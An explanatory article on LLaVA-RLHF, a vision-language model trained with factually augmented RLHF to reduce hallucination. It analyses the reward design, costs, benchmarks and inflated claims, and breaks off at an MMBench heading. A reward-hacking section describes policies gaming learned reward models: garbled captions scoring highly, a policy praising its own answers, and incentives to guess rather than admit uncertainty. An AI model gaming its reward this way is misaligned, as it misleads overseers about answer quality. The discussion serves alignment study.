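# LLaVA-RLHF: factually augmented RLHF against visual hallucination

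## Why vision-language models describe things that are not in the image

LLaVA-RLHF is an open vision-language model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. Zhiqing Sun, Sheng Shen, Shengcao Cao and nine colleagues at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and other institutions released it in September 2023, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their preprint is *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). A revised version appeared under the same title in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024 (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

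LLaVA-RLHF has people compare pairs of a vision-language model's answers, fits a second model to their choices, and trains the first model to score well with the second. The second model also receives facts about the image, such as human-written captions, so an invented detail is less likely to earn a good score.

LLaVA-RLHF is meant to reduce visual hallucinations, which are statements in a model's answer that the image does not support. They arise largely from how researchers build and train vision-language models.

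### How LLaVA learned to talk about images

LLaVA-RLHF starts from LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, made by joining two existing networks. One is the image encoder of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text. It turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. The other is Vicuna, an open chat model that handles only text. Between them sits a single linear layer, a matrix W that converts CLIP's features into vectors of the same size as Vicuna's word embeddings:

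H = W · Z

Z stands for the image features and H for the resulting visual tokens. Vicuna receives the visual tokens and the words of the question, and predicts the answer one token at a time.

Liu and colleagues first froze both networks and fitted only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so LLaVA's training could not recover what CLIP missed. The encoder in LLaVA-RLHF takes images at no more than 336 by 336 pixels, which can be too coarse to read a shop sign across a street.

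A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples without receiving any images. For each photo, Liu and colleagues gave it captions written by people and a list of bounding boxes, each with an object's name and four coordinates. From these it wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises, in the tone of an assistant looking at the picture.

One of the printed examples is a photo of people with luggage around a black SUV in a garage. GPT-4's description places one person on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, which the coordinates support. It adds that all three are working together to pack. The captions mention people trying to fit luggage into the car, but none describes all three as helping. That detail may well be true, but GPT-4 had no way to check it.

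### Where the guessing comes from

Sun and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a photo of a parked, riderless motorcycle and a question asking for the rider's gender. LLaVA answers that the rider is a woman, while LLaVA-SFT+, their improved version of LLaVA, answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF answers that the image shows only a parked motorcycle and does not give enough information. But it adds that the rider could be a man or a woman, and never plainly says that there is no rider.

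Sun and colleagues count false claims about attributes, relations and surroundings as hallucinations, along with invented objects. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that LLaVA, given a photo of a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries, confirmed that it held strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA was not unusually prone to hallucination. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) put the hallucinated share of text from InstructBLIP, one of the best open models of the day, at 30 percent. *HALP* (2026), which covers eight modern vision-language models, reports that the risk of a hallucination is detectable in their internal states before they produce any text.

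Sun and colleagues identify two causes, the more obvious of which is bad training data. The synthetic dialogues that GPT-4 generated contain some errors that filtering missed, and a model that imitates these dialogues learns to make similar errors.

LLaVA-RLHF describes another cause of hallucination, which would remain even if every training answer were true. Its example is a photo of a menu from Roly's Café. A human labeller can read the name and answers "Roly's Café" when asked what the shop is called, but the lettering is too blurred for the model to read. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raises the probability of the labeller's words and does not reward the answer "the sign is too blurred to read". Because the model's image features do not contain the name, the model can learn from this example to answer questions about a shop's name with a confident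 name.

Sun and colleagues credit this argument to a lecture that John Schulman of OpenAI gave at Berkeley in April 2023. It seems right, and it implies that careful labellers may make the problem worse, because they write down more detail than the encoder can resolve. But the paper supports the argument only with a diagram, and none of its experiments separates this cause from plain bad data.

Neither explanation fits the motorcycle example well, since an empty seat is not a small detail. LLaVA's conversation data may help explain it, because Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers. A model trained on such questions has seen few replies that say the question itself is mistaken.

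Reinforcement learning can help prevent hallucination because it grades the model's own answers. "I can't read the sign" can then score higher than a wrong name, if the grader can detect the error.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that can hold a conversation about an image.

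In the next stage, people look at an image, a question and two answers, and pick the better answer. A reward model, which gives any answer a single number, learns to predict their choices by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here r(preferred) is the score for the answer that people chose, r(other) is the score for the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The reward model then gives the human choice a probability of σ(0.8), or 69 percent, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 31 percent and the loss 1.17. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

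In the last stage the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the average of

r(I, x, y) − β · KL(π_RL ‖ π_INIT)

I is the image, x the prompt and y the policy's answer. π_RL is the probability that the policy now gives an answer, and π_INIT is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy. It is the average of log(π_RL / π_INIT) over answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two agree. The constant β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.1, so an answer that the policy now writes ten times as often as the frozen copy would loses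 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

### Whether LLaVA-RLHF was the first

The preprint describes LLaVA-RLHF as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF, and the method as the first successful adaptation of RLHF to "multimodal alignment", to the authors' knowledge. The 2024 version repeats both claims. The project page for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* makes the narrower claim that LLaVA-RLHF is the first *open-source* RLHF-trained large multimodal model for general-purpose use.

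The smaller claim is the one to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 2022. OpenAI first trained it on text and images, then fine-tuned it with RLHF. The card leaves open whether the human trainers compared answers about images or only text, so it's unclear who first used RLHF against visual hallucination, but OpenAI was the first to train a large multimodal model with RLHF. The card had been public for almost a year when the 2024 version repeated the claim.

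DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team adapted RLHF to multimodal systems before LLaVA-RLHF, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The team trained agents that received images and dialogue in a simulated 3D house, where they moved objects and answered questions. Human raters marked moments of progress or error in recordings, making 5.1 million marks in all. The team fitted a reward model to these marks and used reinforcement learning to improve the agents. Although multimodal, the agents were not chatbots built on a large language model.

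Researchers trained image captioning models on human feedback before LLaVA-RLHF. *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (Ling and Fidler, 2017) used rewards derived from people's written corrections, and *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues, 2019) used human ratings.

Gunjal and colleagues published the earlier work closest in purpose to LLaVA-RLHF, a month before it. They had annotators mark false passages in 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP and trained reward models on the marks. Picking the best of 64 answers by reward score cut InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 55 percent in human evaluation. Fine-tuning InstructBLIP directly on the annotations, without a reward model, cut it by 41 percent. They described reinforcement learning as an effective use for their reward models but did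 not run it. LLaVA-RLHF, in September 2023, was therefore not the first project to use a reward model against visual hallucination, but it was apparently the first open vision-language assistant to go through the full RLHF pipeline.

### Reward hacking

The policy is trained on the reward model's scores, which only approximate human judgment. Reward hacking means gaining a higher score without giving better answers. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define the related term "overoptimization" more strictly, as the range in which raising the score lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As the policy moved away from its starting point, true quality first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. The KL term in the objective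 is meant to stop the policy before this decline begins.

In earlier work, Sharma and colleagues trained an image captioner against a learned model of human ratings. The captioner produced badly garbled captions that the rating model scored highly. The rating model's training data had contained nothing like them.

LLaVA-RLHF faced a worse version of this problem because its reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned LLaVA, with a layer on top that outputs a score. Image details that are unclear to the policy are therefore likely to be unclear to the reward model too. If the policy invents a name for the café, the reward model has little basis for scoring the answer except how plausible and helpful it sounds. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers.

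Standard advice was to start the reward model from the chat model, partly to avoid hallucination. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) recommends this because the two models then have the same knowledge, whereas a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. This protects against a reward model that has less knowledge than the chat model, but it doesn't help when neither model can read the sign in the image.

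The usual remedy in 2023 was to keep collecting human comparisons. Anthropic had proposed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) as "iterated online RLHF", in which people judge answers from the latest policy, the developers retrain the reward model on those judgements, and the cycle repeats. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

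Developers still do this, and the drop still occurs. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in production, reward models correctly predicted human choices only 55 to 60 percent of the time on later batches of ordinary chat data, where chance would give 50 percent. One of them reached 74 percent on a batch its training data covered.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls the procedure effective but "expensive and time-consuming". *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds that shorter cycles give better results but require training so many new models that the computation becomes a burden.

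Sun and colleagues also objected that more comparisons might not make a reward model much better at judging images. Later theory gives them some support on quantity. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as long as the KL budget is not the tighter limit. By that formula, going from the 10,000 comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF to Llama 2's 1.4 million would raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues' experiments used text prompts, with a large reward model in place of human judges, and drew every answer from one fixed policy, so they don't measure what fresh comparisons add. Still, a fresh comparison only adds information about which answer people preferred, and does not help the reward model see the image more clearly. Sun and colleagues decided to collect their 10,000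 comparisons once and to give the reward model written facts about the image instead of collecting more.

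## How Factually Augmented RLHF works

Sun and colleagues call their method Factually Augmented RLHF, or Fact-RLHF. It keeps the three stages of ordinary RLHF but changes how answers earn reward. The reward model receives written facts about the image, and rule-based rewards add or subtract points by formula for correctness and length. The stages used these amounts of data:

| Source | Fine-tuning | Human comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
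|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's synthetic examples | 98,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| VQA-v2 (yes/no questions) | 83,000 | – | 10,000 |
| A-OKVQA (multiple-choice questions) | 16,000 | – | 12,000 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 23,000 | – | – |
| Total | 220,000 | 10,000 | 72,000 |

### Fine-tuning LLaVA-SFT+

The first stage produces LLaVA-SFT+, the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Sun and colleagues used 98,000 of LLaVA's 158,000 synthetic examples in this stage and saved the other 60,000 for later. Their project page lists 90,000 instead of 98,000, but only 98,000 brings the total to 158,000.

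The other 122,000 examples come from older human-annotated datasets. VQA-v2 supplies yes-or-no questions about photos. The Flickr30k captions link phrases to the parts of the photo they describe. A-OKVQA contains questions that require some outside knowledge as well as the image. In one example from *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022), a photo shows an old man with the kind of cart people use to avoid walking, and the model should conclude that he has trouble walking.

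LLaVA-SFT+ comes in two sizes, built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna 1.5. Both reuse LLaVA's trained linear layer. The 13B version takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. For the 7B version, the paper gives 256 by 256, but the released checkpoint has 224 in its name. The checkpoint's figure is more likely to be right. This version of CLIP divides an image into squares 14 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image has 16 squares per side, or 256 in total, which may be where the paper's number comes from.

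### Collecting the comparisons

For the second stage, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 of the held-out LLaVA conversations and had a model write new versions of the last reply in each. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which is random enough for two replies to the same question to differ. The paper's main text describes this model as "our SFT model", but the 2024 appendix describes it as the base 7B LLaVA. If the appendix is right, the reward model learned from answers by a weaker model than either policy it later scored.

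Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then chose between the two replies. They answered up to two questions about each pair:

1. Which reply has fewer hallucinations in terms of the image?
2. If that is a tie, which reply is more helpful or less incorrect?

The instructions therefore put honesty before helpfulness and counted admitting uncertainty as part of honesty. Annotators were supposed to prefer a dull but accurate reply to an engaging one with an invented detail. Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left that for later. They trained one model on all the annotators' choices, so its single score combines accuracy and helpfulness.

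The 2024 appendix reports that Sun and colleagues hired 28 workers, using a five-question test to select them. The workers labelled about 540 items each on average, which implies some 15,000 labels in total, so some pairs probably went to more than one worker. Half of the workers labelled about 278 items or fewer, while one labelled 4,006, more than a quarter of the estimated total. Workers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on a held-out set.

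Both versions of the paper give the cost as $3,000 in the introduction. The 2024 appendix gives $5,000 including trials, which may explain the difference. At either figure, each comparison cost no more than 50 cents.

Workers also received worked examples, including one whose label contradicts its explanation. It shows a cat on a couch, with a question about the benefits of the cat's sleeping environment. Response 1 describes the cat's front paws as tucked under its chest, while Response 2 explains in general terms why a soft couch suits a cat. The label marks Response 1 as having fewer hallucinations. But according to the explanation below it, Response 1 is wrong about the paws, which are in front of the chest, and Response 2 is factual.

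The label is probably a mistake, since the paper's overview diagram marks the general answer as better for the same pair. It is unclear whether the workers received the faulty version. If they did, one of the few examples meant to show them good judgement favored the hallucinated answer. The other two printed examples are consistent. In a street scene, both replies contain errors and the less inaccurate one wins, while in a skiing scene, both are accurate and the more helpful one wins.

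### What the reward model receives

The reward model starts as a copy of the 13B LLaVA-SFT+. The difference between an ordinary reward model and the one in Fact-RLHF is a single extra block of text:

| Input | Ordinary reward model | Fact-RLHF reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Yes | Yes |
| Facts | None | Five COCO captions, or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| Question | Yes | Yes |
| Answer to score | Yes | Yes |

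COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Liu and colleagues had used COCO photos to build LLaVA's synthetic data, so the photos already had captions and Sun and colleagues did not have to pay for new ones.

The rationales come closer to stating the answer directly. For A-OKVQA, Schwenk and colleagues showed workers each question with its answer options and asked them to explain, in one or two simple sentences, why a particular answer was correct. They collected three explanations per question. A reward model with these in its input needs little information from the photo to identify the correct option.

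Sun and colleagues supplied the facts both when they trained the reward model and when it scored the policy's answers, so the reward model could learn how captions relate to people's choices. They trained it on the same 10,000 comparisons as the ordinary version, for a single pass to avoid overfitting, with 500 comparisons held out to decide when to stop. All of those comparisons came from LLaVA conversations, whose photos have captions but no rationales, so the reward model apparently received no A-OKVQA rationales until reinforcement learning.

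The policy receives only the image and the question, both in training and in use, so LLaVA-RLHF can answer questions about a photo that nobody has captioned. The captions affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a restaurant sign. One caption contains the words "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours". The policy can't make out the sign clearly and answers "American Fast Food". An ordinary reward model, which sees the sign no more clearly, might well accept this. The augmented reward model can compare the answer with the caption, and in the diagram it gives the answer a reward of 0.0. That number is meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers, and a better answer would score higher.

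That better answer could be "I can't read the sign" or a lucky guess of "Mexican Fast Food". Suppose the reward model gave 2 points for the right cuisine, 1 for admitting uncertainty and 0 for the wrong cuisine. Guessing would then score higher on average whenever the policy had more than an even chance of being right. The caption helps the reward model distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, but the reward for admitting uncertainty depends on what the model learned from the workers' choices.

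Zhiqing Sun used the same technique for text-only models in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which adds written principles to the reward model's input. When the policy began to praise its own answers, which disrupted the scoring, the team added a principle against self-praise and reused the same reward model. Both projects change the reward model's input to avoid collecting new comparisons, but *SALMON*'s principles describe a good answer, while LLaVA-RLHF's captions provide evidence about a particular photo.

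### Rule-based rewards

Some prompts have a known correct answer, so a formula can check the response without a reward model. For the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, Sun and colleagues give 2 points for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect or irrelevant one. They call this a "correctness penalty", although it only adds points.

This bonus is in tension with the aim of teaching the model to admit uncertainty. A reply that declines to choose presumably counts as irrelevant and earns 0, the same as a wrong choice. A random guess earns an average of 1 point on a yes/no question and 0.5 on a question with four options. The bonus therefore always favours guessing on these 22,000 prompts, almost a third of the total. The reward model could offset this, but only if it scored admissions of uncertainty highly enough.

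An incomplete response loses 8 points. This presumably applies mostly to answers that reach the limit of 896 tokens before they end.

The remaining rule concerns length. Sun and colleagues had noticed that RLHF tends to make answers longer, and that longer answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations. They therefore added this term:

length reward = coefficient × (tokens in the answer / 896)

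The coefficient depends on the type of question. For an answer of 200 tokens, the fraction is 200 / 896, or about 0.223, which gives:

| Type of question | Coefficient | Reward for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −2.2 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −8.9 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.6 |

The penalty on descriptions is very large, at about 4.5 points per 100 extra tokens. To offset this, the reward model would have to score the longer answer higher by a gap that corresponds to 99 percent confidence that a human would choose it. On general questions, the penalty is 1.1 points per 100 extra tokens, which corresponds to about 75 percent confidence. Both percentages assume that the terms are added without rescaling.

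For complex reasoning the sign is reversed, so longer answers earn more. The paper describes length only as a penalty and gives no reason for the exception. A plausible reason is that these questions call for step-by-step explanations. The effect is small, at most 2.5 points per answer, but it may apply to many prompts. If the 50,000 conversations used here contain the same share of reasoning exercises as LLaVA's full set, the policy earns more for longer answers on about 24,000 of the 72,000 prompts.

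### Choosing the prompts

Sun and colleagues used only the first question from each of the 50,000 LLaVA conversations, because later questions come with GPT-4's earlier replies, which may contain hallucinations. If one of those replies mentions a dog that isn't in the photo, a policy that continues the conversation consistently will mention the dog too.

It also creates a small mismatch, because the workers had compared *last* replies, with the earlier conversation in view, while the reward model now scored first replies. This affects only LLaVA's conversational examples, since the descriptions and reasoning exercises have a single turn.

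The A-OKVQA training split contains 17,100 questions. Fine-tuning used 16,000 A-OKVQA questions, and reinforcement learning used 12,000. If Sun and colleagues drew both sets from the training split, at least 10,900 of the 12,000 had already appeared in fine-tuning with their answers. The policy may have remembered many of them, in which case it had less to learn from the correctness bonus than it would have had with 12,000 new questions.

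### Reinforcement learning with PPO

PPO repeats a short cycle of writing, scoring and adjusting. In LLaVA-RLHF, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer with the facts in its input, and the rule-based rewards adjust the score.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward score usually arrives only at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies at each token.
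4. A further network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The actual reward minus this prediction is the token's advantage.
5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy has written "The shop is called" and the value model predicts a reward of 1.0 for the rest of the answer. The policy then adds a wrong name, and the actual reward is 0.2. The advantage at that point is −0.8, so the policy becomes less likely to continue with that name when given a similar image.

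PPO limits how far one cycle can change the policy. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the new probability and the probability when the policy wrote the answer. With A as the advantage, it maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. At that value, once a good token has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further in the same cycle brings no gain. This limit applies to each cycle, whereas the KL penalty restrains the total distance from LLaVA-SFT+.

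Most of the settings follow *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods cheaply with simulated human feedback. The algorithm goes through each batch of 512 answers twice, 256 at a time. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model. In *AlpacaFarm*'s early experiments, this worked much better than starting from the fine-tuned model. The KL coefficient is 0.1, five times the 0.02 that *AlpacaFarm* used with human preferences. The constraint on the model may not be stronger, though, because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward scores, which may differ between the two projects.

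Training made four passes through the 72,000 prompts, with 512 answers per cycle. That comes to about 560 cycles, which Sun and colleagues report as around 500. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and then declined along a cosine curve.

### Fitting four models into memory

PPO requires a lot of computation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes to repeated sampling, policy updates and value estimation. In LLaVA-RLHF it also requires four large models at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. At two bytes per parameter, a 13B model takes up about 26 gigabytes, so four separate copies would need 104 gigabytes before any training began. The LLaVA-RLHF code page lists eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

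To fit all four models on one GPU, Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + B · A

The rank is the width of the thin matrices, here 64. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, typical of a 13B model, full training would adjust 26.2 million numbers. LoRA adjusts 2 × 5,120 × 64, or about 655,000, which is 2.5 percent of that. Models that start from the same LLaVA-SFT+ can also share its frozen weights and differ only in their adapters.

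The 7B and 13B policies trained with the same 13B reward model. Compared with the 7B policy, the reward model had a larger language model and higher-resolution images, in addition to the captions. It had the same architecture and image resolution as the 13B policy, so the captions and rationales were its main extra source of information about the photo.

The released reinforcement learning weights are also just an adapter. According to the LLaVA-RLHF model card, users load LLaVA-SFT+ and apply the adapter on top, so they can run the model with or without Fact-RLHF's changes.

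## MMHal-Bench and the measured results

Sun and colleagues tested LLaVA-RLHF on three existing benchmarks and on MMHal-Bench, which they wrote to measure hallucination. Some earlier hallucination tests use only yes-or-no questions, and a model's answers sometimes conflict with its longer descriptions. For example, a model may answer "no" when asked whether a photo contains a dog, then mention a dog when describing the photo. MMHal-Bench therefore uses open questions like those users might ask.

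### The 96 questions

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, each with a photo, one for every combination of eight question types and twelve topics, such as animals, food and vehicles. The types are attributes (such as colour), objects that are not in the photo, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, surroundings, full descriptions, and a mixed group that includes reading text. The photos come from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, a public collection of labelled pictures. The questions are new, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

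One photo shows a slice of toast with nothing on it, and the question is "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?" LLaVA answered yes. Another shows a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, but LLaVA described the cap as red.

Sun and colleagues designed the questions to make the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. This makes the test hard, but it also makes that model a poor baseline, because part of any other model's lead over it comes from how the questions were chosen. The 13B LLaVA scored lower than the 7B version, which the researchers did not use to choose the questions.

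### How GPT-4 rates the answers

The public version of GPT-4 accepted only text when the team built the benchmark, so the judge never receives the photo. It receives the names of objects in the photo, the question, an answer written by a person, and the model's answer. After five worked examples, GPT-4 writes a short explanation and picks a rating:

| Rating | How informative the answer is | Hallucination |
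|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
| 5 | Very | No |
| 4 | Somewhat | No |
| 3 | Not informative | No |
| 2 | Very | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat | Yes |
| 0 | Not informative | Yes |

The benchmark yields an average score and a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers rated below 3. The same average score can come with different hallucination rates. For example, ratings of 6, 4, 0 and 0 average 2.5 with a hallucination rate of 50 percent, while ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average but a rate of 75 percent. A model can also raise its average score by making its answers more informative, without hallucinating less often.

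The scale can also give high scores to short or evasive answers, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A true but uninformative answer earns 3, while the best model in the paper averaged 2.53. A program that replied "I'm not sure" to every question should therefore have ranked first, with a hallucination rate of zero.

### How reliable the ratings are

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. They checked this on answers from the 13B LLaVA and from IDEFICS-80B, a larger open model. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84 and 61 percent of these models' answers, respectively, so labeling every answer a hallucination would have matched human judgments roughly 72 percent of the time, far less often than GPT-4 did. Still, a 6 percent error rate means about six wrong verdicts in 96, which matters when two models differ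 by one or two answers.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed methods from psychological testing to compare hallucination benchmarks. They ran 20 versions of nine open models, with GPT-4o as the judge where a benchmark needed one. Their results for MMHal-Bench and for POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a photo, were:

| Measure | What it compares | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
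|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Two runs of the same test | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Parallel-forms reliability | The original and reworded questions | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Content validity | Share of sampled items that are sound | 79% | 84% |
| Criterion validity | Automatic results and human evaluation | 0.75 | 0.96 |

All the figures except those for content validity are correlations, where 1 means two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly. Test-retest reliability involves no human judgement, so a judge that repeated the same mistakes in every run would score 1. Content validity concerns the questions and reference answers, before any model answers. If the sampled 79 percent holds for all 96 items in MMHal-Bench, about 20 have an unclear question, a faulty reference answer or the wrong type label.

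The 0.75 correlation with human evaluation and the 94 percent agreement measure different things. The agreement figure covers yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, while Yan and colleagues calculated the correlation by comparing the 0-to-6 ratings with people's judgements of whether answers contained hallucinations. Those ratings also depend on how informative an answer is, so even a perfect judge would probably have a correlation below 1. The two figures also come from different judges and different tested models. Yan and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark, which did better on their measures.

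*RLAIF-V*, a 2025 paper on training vision-language models with AI feedback, attributes GPT-4's disagreement with people to incomplete information about the image. The list of objects and short reference answer it receives leave out most of a photo, so it often can't check extra details in a response. People agreed with 85 of 100 comparisons based on MMHal-Bench ratings and 96 of 100 on RefoMB, the paper's own benchmark, which gives GPT-4 image descriptions averaging 706 words.

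### What fine-tuning and RLHF each changed

LLaVA-RLHF starts from LLaVA-SFT+, so only the difference between those two models measures the effect of reinforcement learning. These are the scores that Sun and colleagues report for the three models, all from 2023:

| Model | MMHal score | Hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.55 | 76% | 81.0 | 38.7 | 76.0 |
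| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% | 86.3 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% | 94.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.11 | 84% | 84.9 | 47.5 | 77.1 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% | 85.2 | 57.5 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% | 95.6 | 60.1 | 81.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the MMHal score at both model sizes, but the hallucination rate also rose slightly, by one answer out of 96 at 7B and two at 13B. These increases are well within noise, because a rate near 55 percent measured on 96 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that RLHF raised the hallucination rate, or that it lowered the rate as intended.

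The gains in score are also small. At 13B, the gain of 0.10 is about ten rating points over the whole test, and two answers improving from 0 to 5 would be enough to produce it.

The results by question type are also inconsistent. On questions about absent objects, RLHF raised the 13B model's average from 1.75 to 2.67 but lowered the 7B model's from 2.08 to 1.83. On counting questions, the 13B model's average fell from 3.25 to 2.25 after RLHF. Each type has only 12 questions, so a few answers can produce swings this large.

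Fine-tuning on better data seems to have reduced hallucination more than reinforcement learning did. It cut the hallucination rate from 76 to 67 percent for the 7B model and from 84 to 55 percent for the 13B model, although the selection of questions exaggerates the 13B drop. Both sizes of LLaVA had averaged exactly 0 on questions about absent objects, and most of the improvement on those questions came before reinforcement learning.

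*RLAIF-V* includes an outside test of LLaVA-RLHF, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4V's on 99 RefoMB questions. LLaVA-RLHF's win rate for trustworthiness, which depends on the number of hallucinations, was 26.3 percent, the lowest of any model listed. LLaVA 1.5, a later version of LLaVA without RLHF, reached 36.9 percent. On overall quality, LLaVA-RLHF was slightly ahead, at 17.2 percent against 16.2. The two models differ in more than RLHF, so this comparison can't isolate its effect, but the results fit the pattern of answers becoming more helpful without becoming more accurate.

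### The 60 percent improvement

The paper's abstract claims a 60 percent improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines", without naming one. The baseline that gives the closest figure is LLaVA 7B, which scores 1.55. The 13B LLaVA-RLHF scores 2.53, or 63 percent higher, but that difference includes the effects of the larger model and the new fine-tuning data as well as the effect of RLHF.

The best outside model in the paper is InstructBLIP 13B, with a score of 2.14. LLaVA-RLHF scores 18 percent higher, and its hallucination rate is almost the same, at 57 percent compared with 58 percent for InstructBLIP. LLaVA-RLHF scores 4 percent higher than LLaVA-SFT+ 13B.

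### Later scores on MMHal-Bench

Recent open models of similar size score about twice as high. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) reports a score of 5.0 and a hallucination rate of 19.4 percent for the 8B model of the same name. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) reports 4.82 and 17.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Scores from different papers can't be compared exactly, partly because researchers now use different judges. *SHIELD* (2025) notes that OpenAI has deprecated the GPT-4 version the benchmark originally used, and uses a newer one instead. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 29.2 percent for InternVL3.5-8B, while the paper on synergy heads gives 19.4 percent. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ by a similar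 amount, from 31.6 percent in *MiniCPM-V 4.5* to 39.6 percent in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025). These gaps are several times larger than the difference between LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF.

### LLaVA-Bench and the "94 percent" claim

LLaVA-RLHF reaches 94 percent of text-only GPT-4's performance according to the preprint's abstract, and 96 percent according to the 2024 version. Both figures come from LLaVA-Bench, a set of about 100 questions that mainly tests helpfulness. The 94 percent is the 7B model's score of 94.1, and the 96 percent is the 13B model's 95.6.

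On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 grades the model's answer alongside one that text-only GPT-4 wrote from a description of the image. A score of 94 means the model's grades came to 94 percent of those given to GPT-4's answers, not that 94 percent of the model's answers were correct. Scores can exceed 100, and on the reasoning questions LLaVA-RLHF scored 109.5 at 7B and 110.1 at 13B.

Here reinforcement learning added 7.8 points at 7B and 10.4 at 13B. The largest gains, of about 15 points, were on reasoning questions, the only type for which the training reward favoured longer answers. Scores on conversations and detailed descriptions rose by between 4 and 8 points.

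### MMBench and POPE

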